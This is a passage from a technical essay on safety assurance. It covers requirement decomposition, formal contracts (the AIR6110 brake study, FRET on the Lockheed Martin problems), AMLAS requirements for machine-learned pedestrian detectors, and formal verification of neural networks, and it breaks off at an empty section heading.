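AIR6110, a 2011 industry document, works through the development of a wheel brake system for an imaginary airliner with 300 to 350 seats. Its engineers start from one architecture and revise it three times, using informal analysis. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, a team from Boeing and the research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, repeated the exercise with formal tools in *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System* (2015).

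The system brakes eight wheels through a main hydraulic circuit and a backup. If the backup's pump fails, an accumulator, which stores fluid under pressure, supplies the backup circuit instead. The team broke down five safety requirements, including "loss of all wheel braking … shall be extremely remote", into contracts for the parts. One contract, for a valve that feeds a brake, has no assumptions and guarantees that the valve outputs pressure if and only if it receives pressure and a command to open.

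The models grew from 100 components and 121 contracts for the first architecture to 169 components and 142 contracts for the last. Checking the contracts on the last one took 31 seconds, against 159 for the faster of two methods that analyse the whole model at once. On the first and simplest architecture, the contract check was slower, at 1,428 seconds against 38. Bozzano and colleagues do not report how long people spent writing the models, but it was probably far longer than the computing time.

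The main finding is that the accumulator in the second architecture sits downstream of the valve that selects between the two circuits, so a fault in the accumulator can apply the brakes when nobody has asked for braking. Sanity checks on the formal model exposed this flaw in the second architecture. AIR6110 reports it only for the third, after its engineers had compared designs for the control computer using a system that contained the flaw.

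In the heavily simplified models, wheels are either stopped or rolling, pressure is a whole number from 0 to 10, and the accumulator never runs empty. These simplifications limit what the contracts can express. For example, a valve that receives pressure 10 and passes on pressure 1 satisfies the valve contract, because both values are above zero. The models do not represent how much pressure is needed to stop the aircraft.

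When the team translated the requirements, it also dropped the flight phase and speed and replaced each likelihood with "never". "Inadvertent wheel braking with all wheels locked during takeoff roll" before a certain speed became "never inadvertent wheel braking with all wheels locked". The team dealt with likelihood in a second analysis, which adds component faults to the model and finds the combinations that break each requirement.

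This second analysis can give a very different answer from the proof. One requirement says that undetected braking of a single wheel during takeoff shall be "extremely improbable", which aviation regulators generally take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. For the last architecture, the analysis finds nine single faults that can violate the simplified version of this requirement, with a combined probability of 1.2 in 10,000. Part of the difference may come from the missing flight phase. Bozzano and colleagues do not comment on the difference, but a real safety case would have to address it.

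The second and third architectures have identical fault results, although the second has two separate control computers and the third has one computer with two channels, because the analysis treats the channels as independent. In rare cases a single event, such as a fire in one equipment bay, could destroy both channels. Bozzano and colleagues leave the analysis of such events to future work.

### FRET and the Lockheed Martin problems

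FRET is a NASA tool that helps engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English and translates them into logic. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020) tried it on ten problems that Lockheed Martin had published to test formal tools. Each problem comes with requirements in plain English and a working model, such as an autopilot or a signal monitor. A control engineer, a requirements expert and a verification expert did the work.

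| Stage | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Given in plain English | 74 |
| Translated into logic | 69 |
| Analysed with the Kind2 model checker | 64 |
| – model meets the requirement | 23 |
| – model breaks the requirement | 23 |
| – no answer within two hours | 18 |

Most of these checks test whether a model satisfies a requirement, not whether child requirements satisfy their parent requirement. They are still useful evidence here because a decomposition proof needs the same translation.

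Two of the requirements conflict. One requires the autopilot to go from "transition" to "standby" when the pilot is in control. The other requires it to go from "transition" to "nominal" when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. Both conditions can be true at once, but the autopilot cannot enter both states.

A basic consistency check would miss this conflict, because both requirements hold in any run where the two conditions never coincide. Engineers need a stronger property, realisability, which means that for every possible input, some output meets all the requirements. The conflicting pair is not realisable. Mavridou and colleagues resolved the conflict by adding "and the pilot is not in control" to the second requirement, after which the model passed. Giving the pilot priority is sensible, but it is a decision about intent, which whoever owns the requirement should make.

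Translation exposed other problems too. The team left out two requirements because nobody could work out what they meant, even with the control engineer's help.

The 18 unanswered requirements included all four on a neural network, which needs other methods of proof. The results also depended on which part of a model the team analysed. In the autopilot, the most complex model, Kind2 gave an answer for all eight requirements on the roll control, each in under a second. It could not analyse the five requirements on the complete aircraft, because the top-level components depend on one another in a loop within a single time step, which Kind2's input language does not allow. A second tool reached no decision on them. Parent requirements are usually at this top level, which is a practical reason to prove them from the children's contracts instead of the full model.

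A proof about contracts does not show that the components meet them, so the components must be checked separately. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) describes how formal verification of an aircraft's brake control computer found that the component designs failed to follow a detail of their contracts in both cases examined.

### One sentence, four translations

Even a single sentence can be hard to translate, as a requirement for the same Lockheed Martin autopilot shows. In "roll hold" mode, the autopilot keeps the aircraft banked at a reference angle. The requirement is, in effect, that if the aircraft is banked at more than 30 degrees when the mode engages, the reference shall be 30 degrees in the same direction.

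1. The first version applied the rule at the moment when "banked over 30 degrees and roll hold engaged" became true. FRET's diagrams and simulator showed the team that this was not what they wanted.
2. The second applied it whenever that condition was true.
3. The third applied it only at the moment of entering the mode, which matches the English. The model broke it. With the aircraft banked at −90 degrees, the reference came out as 0 instead of −30.
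4. The fourth changed the requirement so that the reference equals the bank angle one time step earlier. The model passed.

Version 4 no longer sets the reference at 30 degrees, so an aircraft banked steadily at 50 degrees would satisfy it with a reference of 50. Mavridou and colleagues used this version to understand the model, which they believe is incomplete or wrong, and they still count the requirement as broken. A team under pressure to deliver a proof could have stopped at version 4 and reported success.

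Syntax checks cannot distinguish these versions, because all four are well-formed. Suppose an aircraft enters roll hold at 20 degrees and rolls to 40 degrees a minute later. Version 1 would require a reference of 30 degrees, if "engaged" means that the mode is still on, and version 3 would require nothing.

The same difficulty applies to a language model that drafts the formulas, and there are three common ways to score its errors. An evaluator can compare the draft's text with an expert's formula, but this wrongly penalises a correct draft that is written differently. A solver can check whether each formula entails the other, which tests meaning and gives a concrete example where they differ. Or people can label example runs as acceptable or unacceptable and check whether the formula classifies them the same way. FRET's developers test their own translator with a version of the last method,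 using generated runs with known answers, and have found and corrected discrepancies.

Both of the better methods measure agreement with somebody's interpretation. If the expert's reference formula is version 1, a language model that produces version 3 is marked wrong. An average score would also be weak support for a particular decomposition, because one mistranslated child requirement can invalidate the whole proof. For a safety requirement, it is more useful to show the engineer a few runs that the formula allows and a few that it forbids, and ask whether each is classified correctly.

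### How much depends on the model

Hawkins and Kelly object that formal analysis relies on the accuracy of the model's assumptions. In lecture slides on assurance cases, Rushby (2016), a computer scientist at SRI International, lists several ways a verification can mislead. The property may not mean what the engineers think it does. They may have formalised the environment wrongly, or modelled only part of the problem. The top claim may also be wrong.

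The examples above include each of these. The first version of the roll hold rule meant something its writers did not intend. The assumption of speeds up to 30 km/h may be false on the hills along the shuttle's route, the brake model does not represent whether the pressure is sufficient, and the Warsaw requirement covered half of what it should have.

Defenders of formal analysis reply that assumptions are open to criticism once they are written down. The wheel brake study supports this. Bozzano and colleagues found that AIR6110 leaves out important information because its writers treated it as background knowledge, and the team had to get it from brake specialists. The tools' diagrams and fault trees helped the specialists correct the models.

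This reply is strongest for quantities that are already in the model. If the road's grip is a variable, the solver will flag a missing assumption about it even when nobody on the team has thought of rain. If the model leaves out grip, the proof succeeds without that assumption, and the team may be more confident than before.

### Whether formal arguments have shown a benefit

A team can formalise the argument of an assurance case as well as the requirements. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveys twenty papers that propose this in some form. Six of them claim or imply that machine checking justifies more confidence in the conclusions, but none provides substantial evidence that it does.

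Graydon's explanation distinguishes formal from informal fallacies. A formal fallacy is a flaw in an argument's structure, such as assuming the conclusion or using incompatible premises, and a program can find it. An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean. His example is a short program that "proves" that the Desert Bank, a financial institution, is next to a river, because banks are next to rivers. The logic is valid, so a proof checker will accept it.

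Only one of the twenty papers tried to show that real safety arguments contain the kind of error a machine could catch. It cited a review that found 45 fallacies in three safety arguments, including ambiguous language, missing evidence and reasons that did not support the claim. Graydon points out that none of the seven types of fallacy found was strictly formal.

Formality also limits who can read the result. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not know symbolic logic, and they are often the ones who would notice that a premise is false.

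Graydon's survey has limits. He selected the papers alone, and when a search returned many results he looked only at the first sixty. The survey also concerns whole assurance arguments, and he accepts that engineers can sometimes prove that code meets a formal specification. A decomposition falls somewhere between a whole argument and such a proof, because a solver is well suited to checking the arithmetic of the shuttle's stopping distance but not to deciding whether "pedestrian" includes a child on a scooter.

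The autopilot's conflicting requirements are a real example of incompatible premises, an error that machines can catch. But they come from a set of problems that Lockheed Martin designed to challenge formal tools, so they do not indicate how common such conflicts are in ordinary projects. The wheel brake and FRET studies are also limited as evidence because the tools' developers took part in both, and neither study compared its results with those of a careful manual review.

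Some of the benefit may come from writing the assumptions down, in any language. Graydon discusses work by Haley and colleagues, who split security arguments into a formal outer part and informal inner arguments about its premises. Some of their industrial partners saw no use in the formal part. Haley and colleagues answered that it supplies the assumptions to test, but Graydon notes that they did not explain why it has to be formal to do so. Writing the shuttle's satisfaction argument in plain English had already shown that nobody had measured the wet road.

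Graydon proposes to settle such questions by experiment, for example by measuring how many formal fallacies human reviewers miss and how long formalisation takes. Researchers could run a similar trial on decompositions by planting known faults in several sets of requirements. One group of engineers would use a solver, another would spend the same number of hours on written satisfaction arguments, and the researchers would count the faults each group found.

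## Turning a component requirement into requirements on a model and its data

The team building the shuttle's controller can break its requirement down until each piece describes a few lines of code, such as "when a detection arrives, command full braking". A reviewer can then compare those lines with the requirement above them. The detector is a learned component, and its requirement, P1, is to detect the pedestrian by the time the shuttle is 15 m away. To build the detector, people draw boxes around the pedestrians in a large set of images, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's boxes mostly match the ones people drew. Nobody writes a rule below P1 such as "if the shape has a head and two legs, report a pedestrian".

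The requirements below P1 therefore set performance targets for the model, list the conditions in which it has to meet them, and specify the images and labels. The decomposition claim is then that a model that meets these targets, on data of this kind, will achieve what P1 was meant to achieve.

### The semantic gap

A new bus driver already knows what a pedestrian is. When a model replaces the driver, someone has to put that knowledge into the requirements or the data. Whatever they leave out is part of the semantic gap, which Simon Burton and colleagues discussed in 2020.

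Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, apply the idea to learned components. They expect the gap to be large because the model takes over complex perception and decisions from an accountable person. They add that in open surroundings such as a street, it is very hard to write a credible set of concrete requirements, let alone a complete one.

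Hawkins and colleagues object to treating the data as the requirement, as machine learning developers often do, because safety depends on rare events. They see the appeal, since the model learns what a pedestrian is from the examples. But a set of 100,000 labelled pedestrians might include ten who have fallen over, and the data doesn't specify that the shuttle must stop for those ten as reliably as for the rest.

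### From a crossing to a bounding box

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. Its six stages are scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It starts from the safety requirements that system engineers have allocated to the component and assumes they are correct. The safety case for the whole system has to show that they are. The second stage turns the allocated requirements into requirements on the model. Its argument includes a claim that the new requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones, similar to the claim SACE makes at each higher tier.

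The pedestrian example in AMLAS draws on *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020). A self-driving car approaches a UK crossing in daylight at up to 60 km/h. The first three rows below come from that paper and the last two from AMLAS.

| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing |
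| Detector | At 50 m from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position |
| Detector, in more detail | Miss no one in more than 1 in 5 frames; place each pedestrian within 50 cm |
| Model, performance | Identify the presence of any person in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93; locate them within 5 pixels |
| Model, robustness | Perform as required in the full range of lighting; identify a person in any pose |

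Performance here means a score on a stated measure. Robustness means the model still performs well on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data.

Gauerhof and colleagues give reasons for most of the detector's figures, so readers can check them. They choose 50 m because, they say, a car travelling at 60 km/h on a damp road needs "around 50 metres" to stop if it loses 20 km/h per second. But at that rate the car stops in 3 seconds and covers only 25 m. It would cover 50 m in that time if it did not slow down. The error is safe because it leaves 25 m for the system to react.

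The limit of 1 in 5 frames allows for a computer that cannot find every object in every frame, and for a later component that ignores changes lasting a single frame. But the requirement sets no length for the sequence it applies to. The camera takes 30 frames a second, so over five seconds the detector could miss a pedestrian in 30 of 150 frames and still meet the limit. If those 30 were consecutive, the car would travel 17 m without detecting the pedestrian.

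AMLAS gives 0.93 and 5 pixels as examples and does not derive them. Accuracy is also a poor measure here. If people appear in only 5% of frames, a detector that never reports anyone is right 95% of the time and so meets the 0.93 requirement.

The 5-pixel limit presumably translates the 50 cm limit into the image. For illustration, take a single camera 1.3 m above a flat road, with a 50-degree field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide. For a pedestrian 50 m away, an error of 5 pixels sideways is about 18 cm. If the software judges distance by where the pedestrian's feet touch the road, though, 5 pixels up or down changes the answer by 6 to 8 m. (The car in the example has a stereo camera, which can measure distance in another way.)

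Another AMLAS requirement is that every bounding box the model produces shall be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. Gauerhof and colleagues apply the same rule to the boxes people draw on the training images. Both uses are sensible, but the first has to be checked by testing the model and the second by auditing the labels. The model also needs a separate requirement to detect pedestrians, because a model that draws no boxes would satisfy this one.

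### Requirements on the data

AMLAS sorts data requirements under four properties: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote fourteen such requirements and compared them with JAAD, a public set of driving videos.

| Property | Example requirement | What they found in JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Crossings are of types found on UK roads | No UK recordings, and no pelican crossings |
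| Completeness | A sufficient range of weather and of distances from the crossing | No fog, which the car must handle; most pedestrians are very close |
| Accuracy | Every pedestrian has a correct label | Little information on how anyone checked the labels |
| Balance | Comparable numbers for each relevant class and feature | No control over the numbers |

JAAD met the requirements on image format and camera position but lacked people with disabilities and people carrying umbrellas. An average score on JAAD would not have shown any of this, which is a good reason to write down the data requirements before choosing the data.

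The team also trained a detector on JAAD. Its miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm settings, was 29% for all pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall. The rate was 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels and about 8% for those between 100 and 200 pixels. On the illustrative camera above, an adult 1.7 m tall is about 47 pixels tall at 50 m, so even the figure for the 50-to-75-pixel group would exclude most of the people that the 50 m requirement is about.

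All five completeness requirements call for a "sufficient" range of something, which can't be tested until someone decides what is sufficient, such as how many foggy images. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is more definite in a later example about detecting stop signs. It lists levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, and requires images of every viable combination. The list gives 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. It is clear whether a dataset meets this requirement, but few datasets will meet it.

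AMLAS also requires a report that justifies the data requirements and explains why data that meets them will preserve the intent of the model's safety requirements. This report serves the same purpose as a satisfaction argument, but for the step from the model's safety requirements to the data requirements.

### What 95% recall means for the shuttle

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the shuttle's detector has a recall of 95% per frame, so it finds a pedestrian in 95 of every 100 images that contain one. The camera takes ten images a second. At 30 km/h, the shuttle takes 0.6 s to go from 20 m to 15 m away from a pedestrian, so the detector has six frames to satisfy P1.

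If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all six frames is 0.05⁶, or about 1.6 in 100 million. If the detector misses the same people in every frame, the chance is 5%. The recall is the same in both cases, but the second risk is about 3 million times the first. A real detector will be somewhere in between. Its errors are unlikely to be independent, because frames a tenth of a second apart show the same coat, the same background and the same raindrop on the lens.

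The perception team's 0.2 s filter on brief detections makes failure more likely. If the filter requires detections in two successive frames, and errors are independent, the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 2,000.

The average can also hide a group of people whom the detector mostly fails to see. Suppose 2% of pedestrians use wheelchairs and the detector's recall for them is 40%. With a recall of 96.1% for everyone else, the overall figure is still 95%:

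0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 96.1% = 95%

Even without the filter, and even if errors are independent within each group, the detector misses a wheelchair user in all six frames 4.7% of the time (0.6⁶). Across all pedestrians, the rate is about 1 in 1,100, roughly 60,000 times the original estimate.

A requirement closer to P1 would count approaches instead of frames. It could limit how often the detector fails to report a pedestrian before 15 m, separately for each listed group of people and each kind of weather. Checking it takes many more test runs, and it protects only the listed groups.

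### Where the thresholds come from

Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed the research on this step in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*. They conclude that neither SACE nor AMLAS gives detailed guidance on how to define, structure and judge requirements for a learned component, or how to demonstrate that they trace back to higher-level requirements. Hawkins co-wrote both methods, so this is partly a criticism of his own work.

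The stop-sign example shows the difficulty. It begins with three requirements on the detector:

- detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 m
- report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames
- place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position

Paterson and colleagues replace these with one target for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines misses, false alarms and how well the boxes overlap, so a model with very few false alarms could reach 0.90 while missing too many signs.

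They accept that the team must show that 0.90 is enough to satisfy all three requirements. For position, they propose to show that boxes too poor to meet the precision target also break the 1.2 m limit. But the team needs to show the converse, that any model that breaks the 1.2 m limit also fails the precision target. Otherwise a model could meet the target and still put signs in the wrong place.

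A second York paper, *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), sets numerical requirements for a system that keeps a car in its motorway lane. At the top level, the chance of the car leaving the safe part of the road must be less than 1 in 100 million per hour. At the next level down, the perception subsystem must not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames. The model must then have an accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 and a position error within a set limit. A trace table links each of the model's requirements to the paragraph that justifies it.

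Unlike the AMLAS example, this derivation allows for errors that persist. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the chance of an error grows by 5% with each frame, and calculate that the model can be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, an accuracy of 0.973. They then relax the required accuracy to 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They cite other safeguards in the car and the results of validation as reasons, but don't show how much either contributes.

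The 2.7% figure is doubtful too. Multiplying 143 error probabilities, each 5% larger than the one before, reproduces it, but from the 76th frame onwards the values are greater than 1, so they can't be probabilities.

The position requirement has a simpler fault. It limits the mean *squared* error to 0.66 m, but squared error is measured in square metres. A model with a typical error of 0.8 m has a mean squared error of 0.64 m², so it would pass even though the parent requirement allows only 0.66 m.

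The paper is short and leaves the full derivations to later work, so some of these questions may have good answers. Unlike most of the other examples, it gives its reasons, so a reviewer can check them, which would not be possible if it stated only the requirement "accuracy at least 0.889".

### Process records and labels

Process evidence for a learned component includes a lot about data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. The process produces 34 items of safety evidence, and the team had to work out many of the details itself, even for a deliberately narrow set of driving conditions. The required items include a log of how the team obtained its data and a log of decisions during training. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) describes a machine learning version of failure mode and effects analysis, which systematically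 lists what can go wrong and with what result. For the shuttle, one entry might be "annotators skip people who are partly behind a parked car".

Labelling instructions deserve the same attention as a safety requirement. For example, to check whether a model locates pedestrians to within 50 cm, everyone has to agree which part of a pedestrian's body defines their position. AMLAS suggests the part nearest the roadway.

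Even with instructions, labels depend on the annotators' judgement. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. A labelling tool that made people organise their decisions improved consistency. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages, but the annotators' idea of a pedestrian matters most in unclear cases, such as a child on a scooter or a person getting out of a car.

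Labels can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. In a medical study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model's errors fell by 30% in relative terms when researchers replaced labels decided by a majority vote of three eye specialists with labels decided by adjudication among the same specialists.

Errors in the labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the shuttle's test images contain 1,000 pedestrians and the annotators overlooked 30 of them, mostly at dusk. The detector finds 931 of the 970 labelled pedestrians and none of the other 30. Its measured recall is 96%, which meets a 95% target, but its real recall is 93.1%. Adding test images labelled by the same annotators would not fix this.

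### Trace links after retraining

In ordinary software, a team can trace a requirement down to the code that implements it, but no particular part of a neural network implements "identify a person in any pose". Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe a proposal by Aravantinos and Diehl to replace the lowest level of requirements with the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings, and to trace to those instead. Shahbeigi and Hawkins think the proposal needs more detail before anyone can judge it.

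Retraining a model can invalidate the link between two requirements without changing either of them. Suppose the shuttle team retrains the detector with added images of rainy streets. Overall recall rises from 95% to 96%, but recall for wheelchair users falls from 90% to 70%. Neither P1 nor the performance target has changed, and the new model meets the target, so an impact analysis that starts from edited requirements finds nothing to recheck. Retraining on the same data can also invalidate the link, because training involves chance and, as Paterson and colleagues note, each resulting model is distinct.

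A practical remedy is to link each requirement to a specific version of the model, its data and its test results, and to treat those links as suspect after retraining. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few concrete solutions in the literature. They favour satisfaction arguments that connect performance measures to data requirements and operating conditions, so that the reasoning can be rechecked when the model changes.

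### Reviewing a model nobody can read

An engineer could read the Airbus's spoiler logic and question it. The shuttle's detector is a file of numbers, and a reviewer cannot tell from reading it what the model treats as a pedestrian. The reviewer can still examine the performance targets, the data requirements, a sample of labelled images, the results for each group of people and the cases the model got wrong. The reviewer can find from these that the data contains no umbrellas, but will not find that the model has learned to rely on an accidental feature, such as the pavement behind most pedestrians, unless the test images include people without that feature.

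AMLAS lists two common ways to validate the model's requirements: this kind of review by domain experts, and a simulation in which a stand-in for the model meets the requirements and the team watches what the whole system does. The simulation tests the requirements separately from the model, which is what a decomposition claim needs. The shuttle team could build one fake detector that misses pedestrians in a random 5% of frames and another that misses 5% of pedestrians in every frame they appear in. Both meet a target of 95% recall. In the simulator, a shuttle using the second detector would fail to stop for one pedestrian in 20, so the team would learn that its target was too weak before training a model.

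### Partial specifications

If nobody can write a complete definition of a pedestrian, engineers can still write down some things that must be true. Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki proposed such partial specifications in 2019, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe how a team can use them at several stages of development. For the shuttle, a partial specification might include these statements:

- A pedestrian does not move 5 m between one frame and the next.
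- A mirror image of a street contains the same number of pedestrians as the original.
- A person who walks behind a litter bin is still there.
- Anything with a human head, trunk and limbs, moving along the road under its own power, is a pedestrian.

These put back some of the explicit rules that a reviewer of ordinary software would expect. The team can use them to look for label errors, generate tests and monitor the detector while the shuttle is running.

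The first three statements describe consistent behaviour, and a detector that never reports anyone satisfies all of them. Only the fourth requires the detector to find anyone, and it doesn't cover a person being pushed in a wheelchair. Using a rule to reject detections can also do harm. Shahbeigi and Hawkins mention jointed stick figures as an intuitive way to represent pedestrians, but a check that accepted only upright figures would reject a correct detection of someone who had fallen.

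Shahbeigi and Hawkins accept that it is hard to decide when a partial specification is sufficient, and expect monitoring in operation to cover some of what is missing. A monitor can detect that a pedestrian has vanished between frames, but it has much less information to work with if the detector missed the person in every frame.

### Standards for machine learning

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full international standard. According to the British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it addresses risks from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI elements. In a worked example, BSI applies it to a traffic-sign detector, refines the AI system's safety requirements and uses the resulting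 documents as evidence in an assurance argument. A shuttle team following the specification would therefore have to document how it derived its recall target from P1.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its guidance on machine learning as a concept paper. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the original version as the agency's first usable guidance for "Level 1" machine learning, which assists a human. A second issue in 2024 extended the guidance to closer teamwork between people and AI. EASA expects applicants to define the conditions in which the learned component will operate and to set requirements on the data, including completeness and representativeness. The concept paper is not a regulation, but EASA has been preparing formal rules to follow it.

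SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, on developing and certifying aircraft products that use machine learning. It is meant to fill the gap in DO-178C for components that have no low-level software requirements to verify. It was still a draft at the start of 2025, so an aircraft project should agree with its certification authority on which text applies before citing it.

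Other industries have had less guidance. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* reports that established standards mostly apply the same requirements to AI as to conventional software and say little about which measures demonstrate safety. The institute considered ISO/IEC TS 22440 the most promising replacement, but it was still under development at the time and nobody could apply it yet.

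## What formal verification can prove about a neural network

A reviewer cannot read the shuttle's detector, but it is still a very long formula, so a program can in principle prove things about it. A test shows what the detector does on one image, whereas a proof covers every input in a set, including inputs nobody has recorded. The difficulty is deciding what to prove, because the program needs a condition on the numbers that enter and leave the network, but the detector's requirement, P1, is about pedestrians.

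### What a verifier takes and returns

A network verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs, and a property that the outputs should have for every input in that set. It also has a time limit. It returns one of three answers:

- The property holds for every input in the set.
- The property fails, and here is a counterexample, an input that breaks it.
- No answer, because time ran out or the method was too weak.

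*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property is true whenever the verifier returns "holds", and as complete if it returns "holds" whenever the property is true. An assurance case depends mostly on soundness, since incompleteness only wastes time.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verifier's answer that a property holds is harder to check, because many verifiers give no proof that a separate program could check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on the field's yearly competition, lists such proofs as a long-term goal.

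### A proof with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network decides how much the shuttle should slow down when it drifts from the centre of its lane. The input x is the drift in metres, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The network has two neurons, and each applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x)
- y = h₁ + h₂, the cut in speed in m/s

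The property is that the network never cuts the speed by more than 1.5 m/s. It holds because y is the size of the drift, which never exceeds 1.

Bound propagation calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove that the sum stays within 1.5. The range is too wide because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

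Branch-and-bound splits the problem and tries again on each piece:

- For x from −1 to 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1.
- For x from 0 to 1, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1.

Both pieces stay under 1.5, so the property holds. If the limit were 0.8, the two pieces would not be enough to decide whether the property holds, but the verifier could try x = 1, get y = 1 and return x = 1 as a counterexample.

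Bounds written in terms of x avoid the split here. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. The x cancels when these bounds are added, so y is at most 1. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools combine linear bounds like these with branch-and-bound and run the calculation on graphics processors.

Splitting can take a long time because each neuron that might be on or off doubles the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good bounds usually rule out most cases early, but no known method is fast on every network.

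### Networks whose inputs are physical quantities

For almost a decade, researchers have tested verifiers on neural networks trained for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. There are 45 networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network's five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and its five outputs score possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

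An engineer can write safety properties for these networks directly. For example, a property could require that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. "Close", "ahead" and "approaching" each become a range on an input, and a pilot could read the ranges and disagree with them.

The 2026 competition used ten properties, giving 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools settled every combination, with under two minutes allowed for each. In the original work, checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47, so a verifier can settle every case in a benchmark even when the networks violate the required property in about a quarter of them.

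A proved property still falls short of the parent requirement that the aircraft do not collide, because the property concerns a single advisory. A collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond to them. Closed-loop proofs cover the network together with the machine it controls. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition for such proofs, with four tools and 12 problems.

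A vertical version of the collision-avoidance problem requires that the aircraft never come within both 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, which is much closer to the parent requirement. The model assumes that the other aircraft holds its course, so a proof would not cover cases where it turns or climbs.

Another problem is adaptive cruise control. A small network sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its distance to the car in front and a few similar numbers. The car in front suddenly brakes, and for the next 5 seconds the gap must stay at or above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. A closed-loop tool proves this roughly as follows:

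1. Start with ranges for both cars' positions and speeds.
2. Bound every acceleration the network could command in those ranges.
3. Bound every position and speed the cars could reach by the network's next decision, 0.1 seconds later.
4. Repeat until 5 seconds have passed, and check that the gap is large enough throughout.

The ranges tend to widen at each step because they include some states that can't occur, and this widening makes long proofs difficult. The car in front starts at about 32 m/s and brakes at about 2 m/s², so it would need around 16 seconds to stop, and the proof covers less than a third of that time.

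### Networks whose inputs are pixels

Nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. If someone could, there would be no need to train a detector.

Researchers therefore prove substitutes, most often local robustness. They take one image, let every pixel value change slightly, and check whether the network's output stays the same. A common limit is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. In a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, each of the 8,112 values can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same. This gives 3⁸¹¹² possible images, a number with nearly 3,900 digits. They all look like the same photograph with faint noise, but there are too many to test individually.

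Replacing P1 with local robustness is a decomposition step, and it needs the same justification as any other. Suppose a team proves that the detector's output is stable around each of its 10,000 test images. For P1 to follow, at least two further premises would have to be true:

- The detector is right on all 10,000 images.
- Every view of a pedestrian that the camera will meet on the route is within 1/255 of one of those images at every pixel.

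The team can check the first premise, but the second is false. Hundreds of pixels change by far more than 1/255 when a pedestrian in a dark coat takes one step in front of a pale wall, or when a raindrop lands on the lens. The correctness premise matters too, because a detector that misses someone in a wheelchair can go on missing them when the pixels change slightly.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that robustness around single points provides no evidence that the system is robust, and that vision networks may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. They are more hopeful about other learned components, such as planners.

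That seems slightly too strong, since a detector that loses a pedestrian when the pixels change by one step has a defect worth knowing about. But the substitute can also pull against the parent requirement. Ladner and colleagues include results for two image classifiers of the same design, trained so that verifiers could prove robustness at different limits:

| Limit on pixel changes | Correct on ordinary test images | Correct and proved robust |
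|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

A team that asked for the larger limit would get a stronger guarantee around each image but many more wrong answers on ordinary images. To justify the substitute, the team would need separate evidence that detectors with greater proven robustness also miss fewer people on the route.

### What the tools solved in 2026

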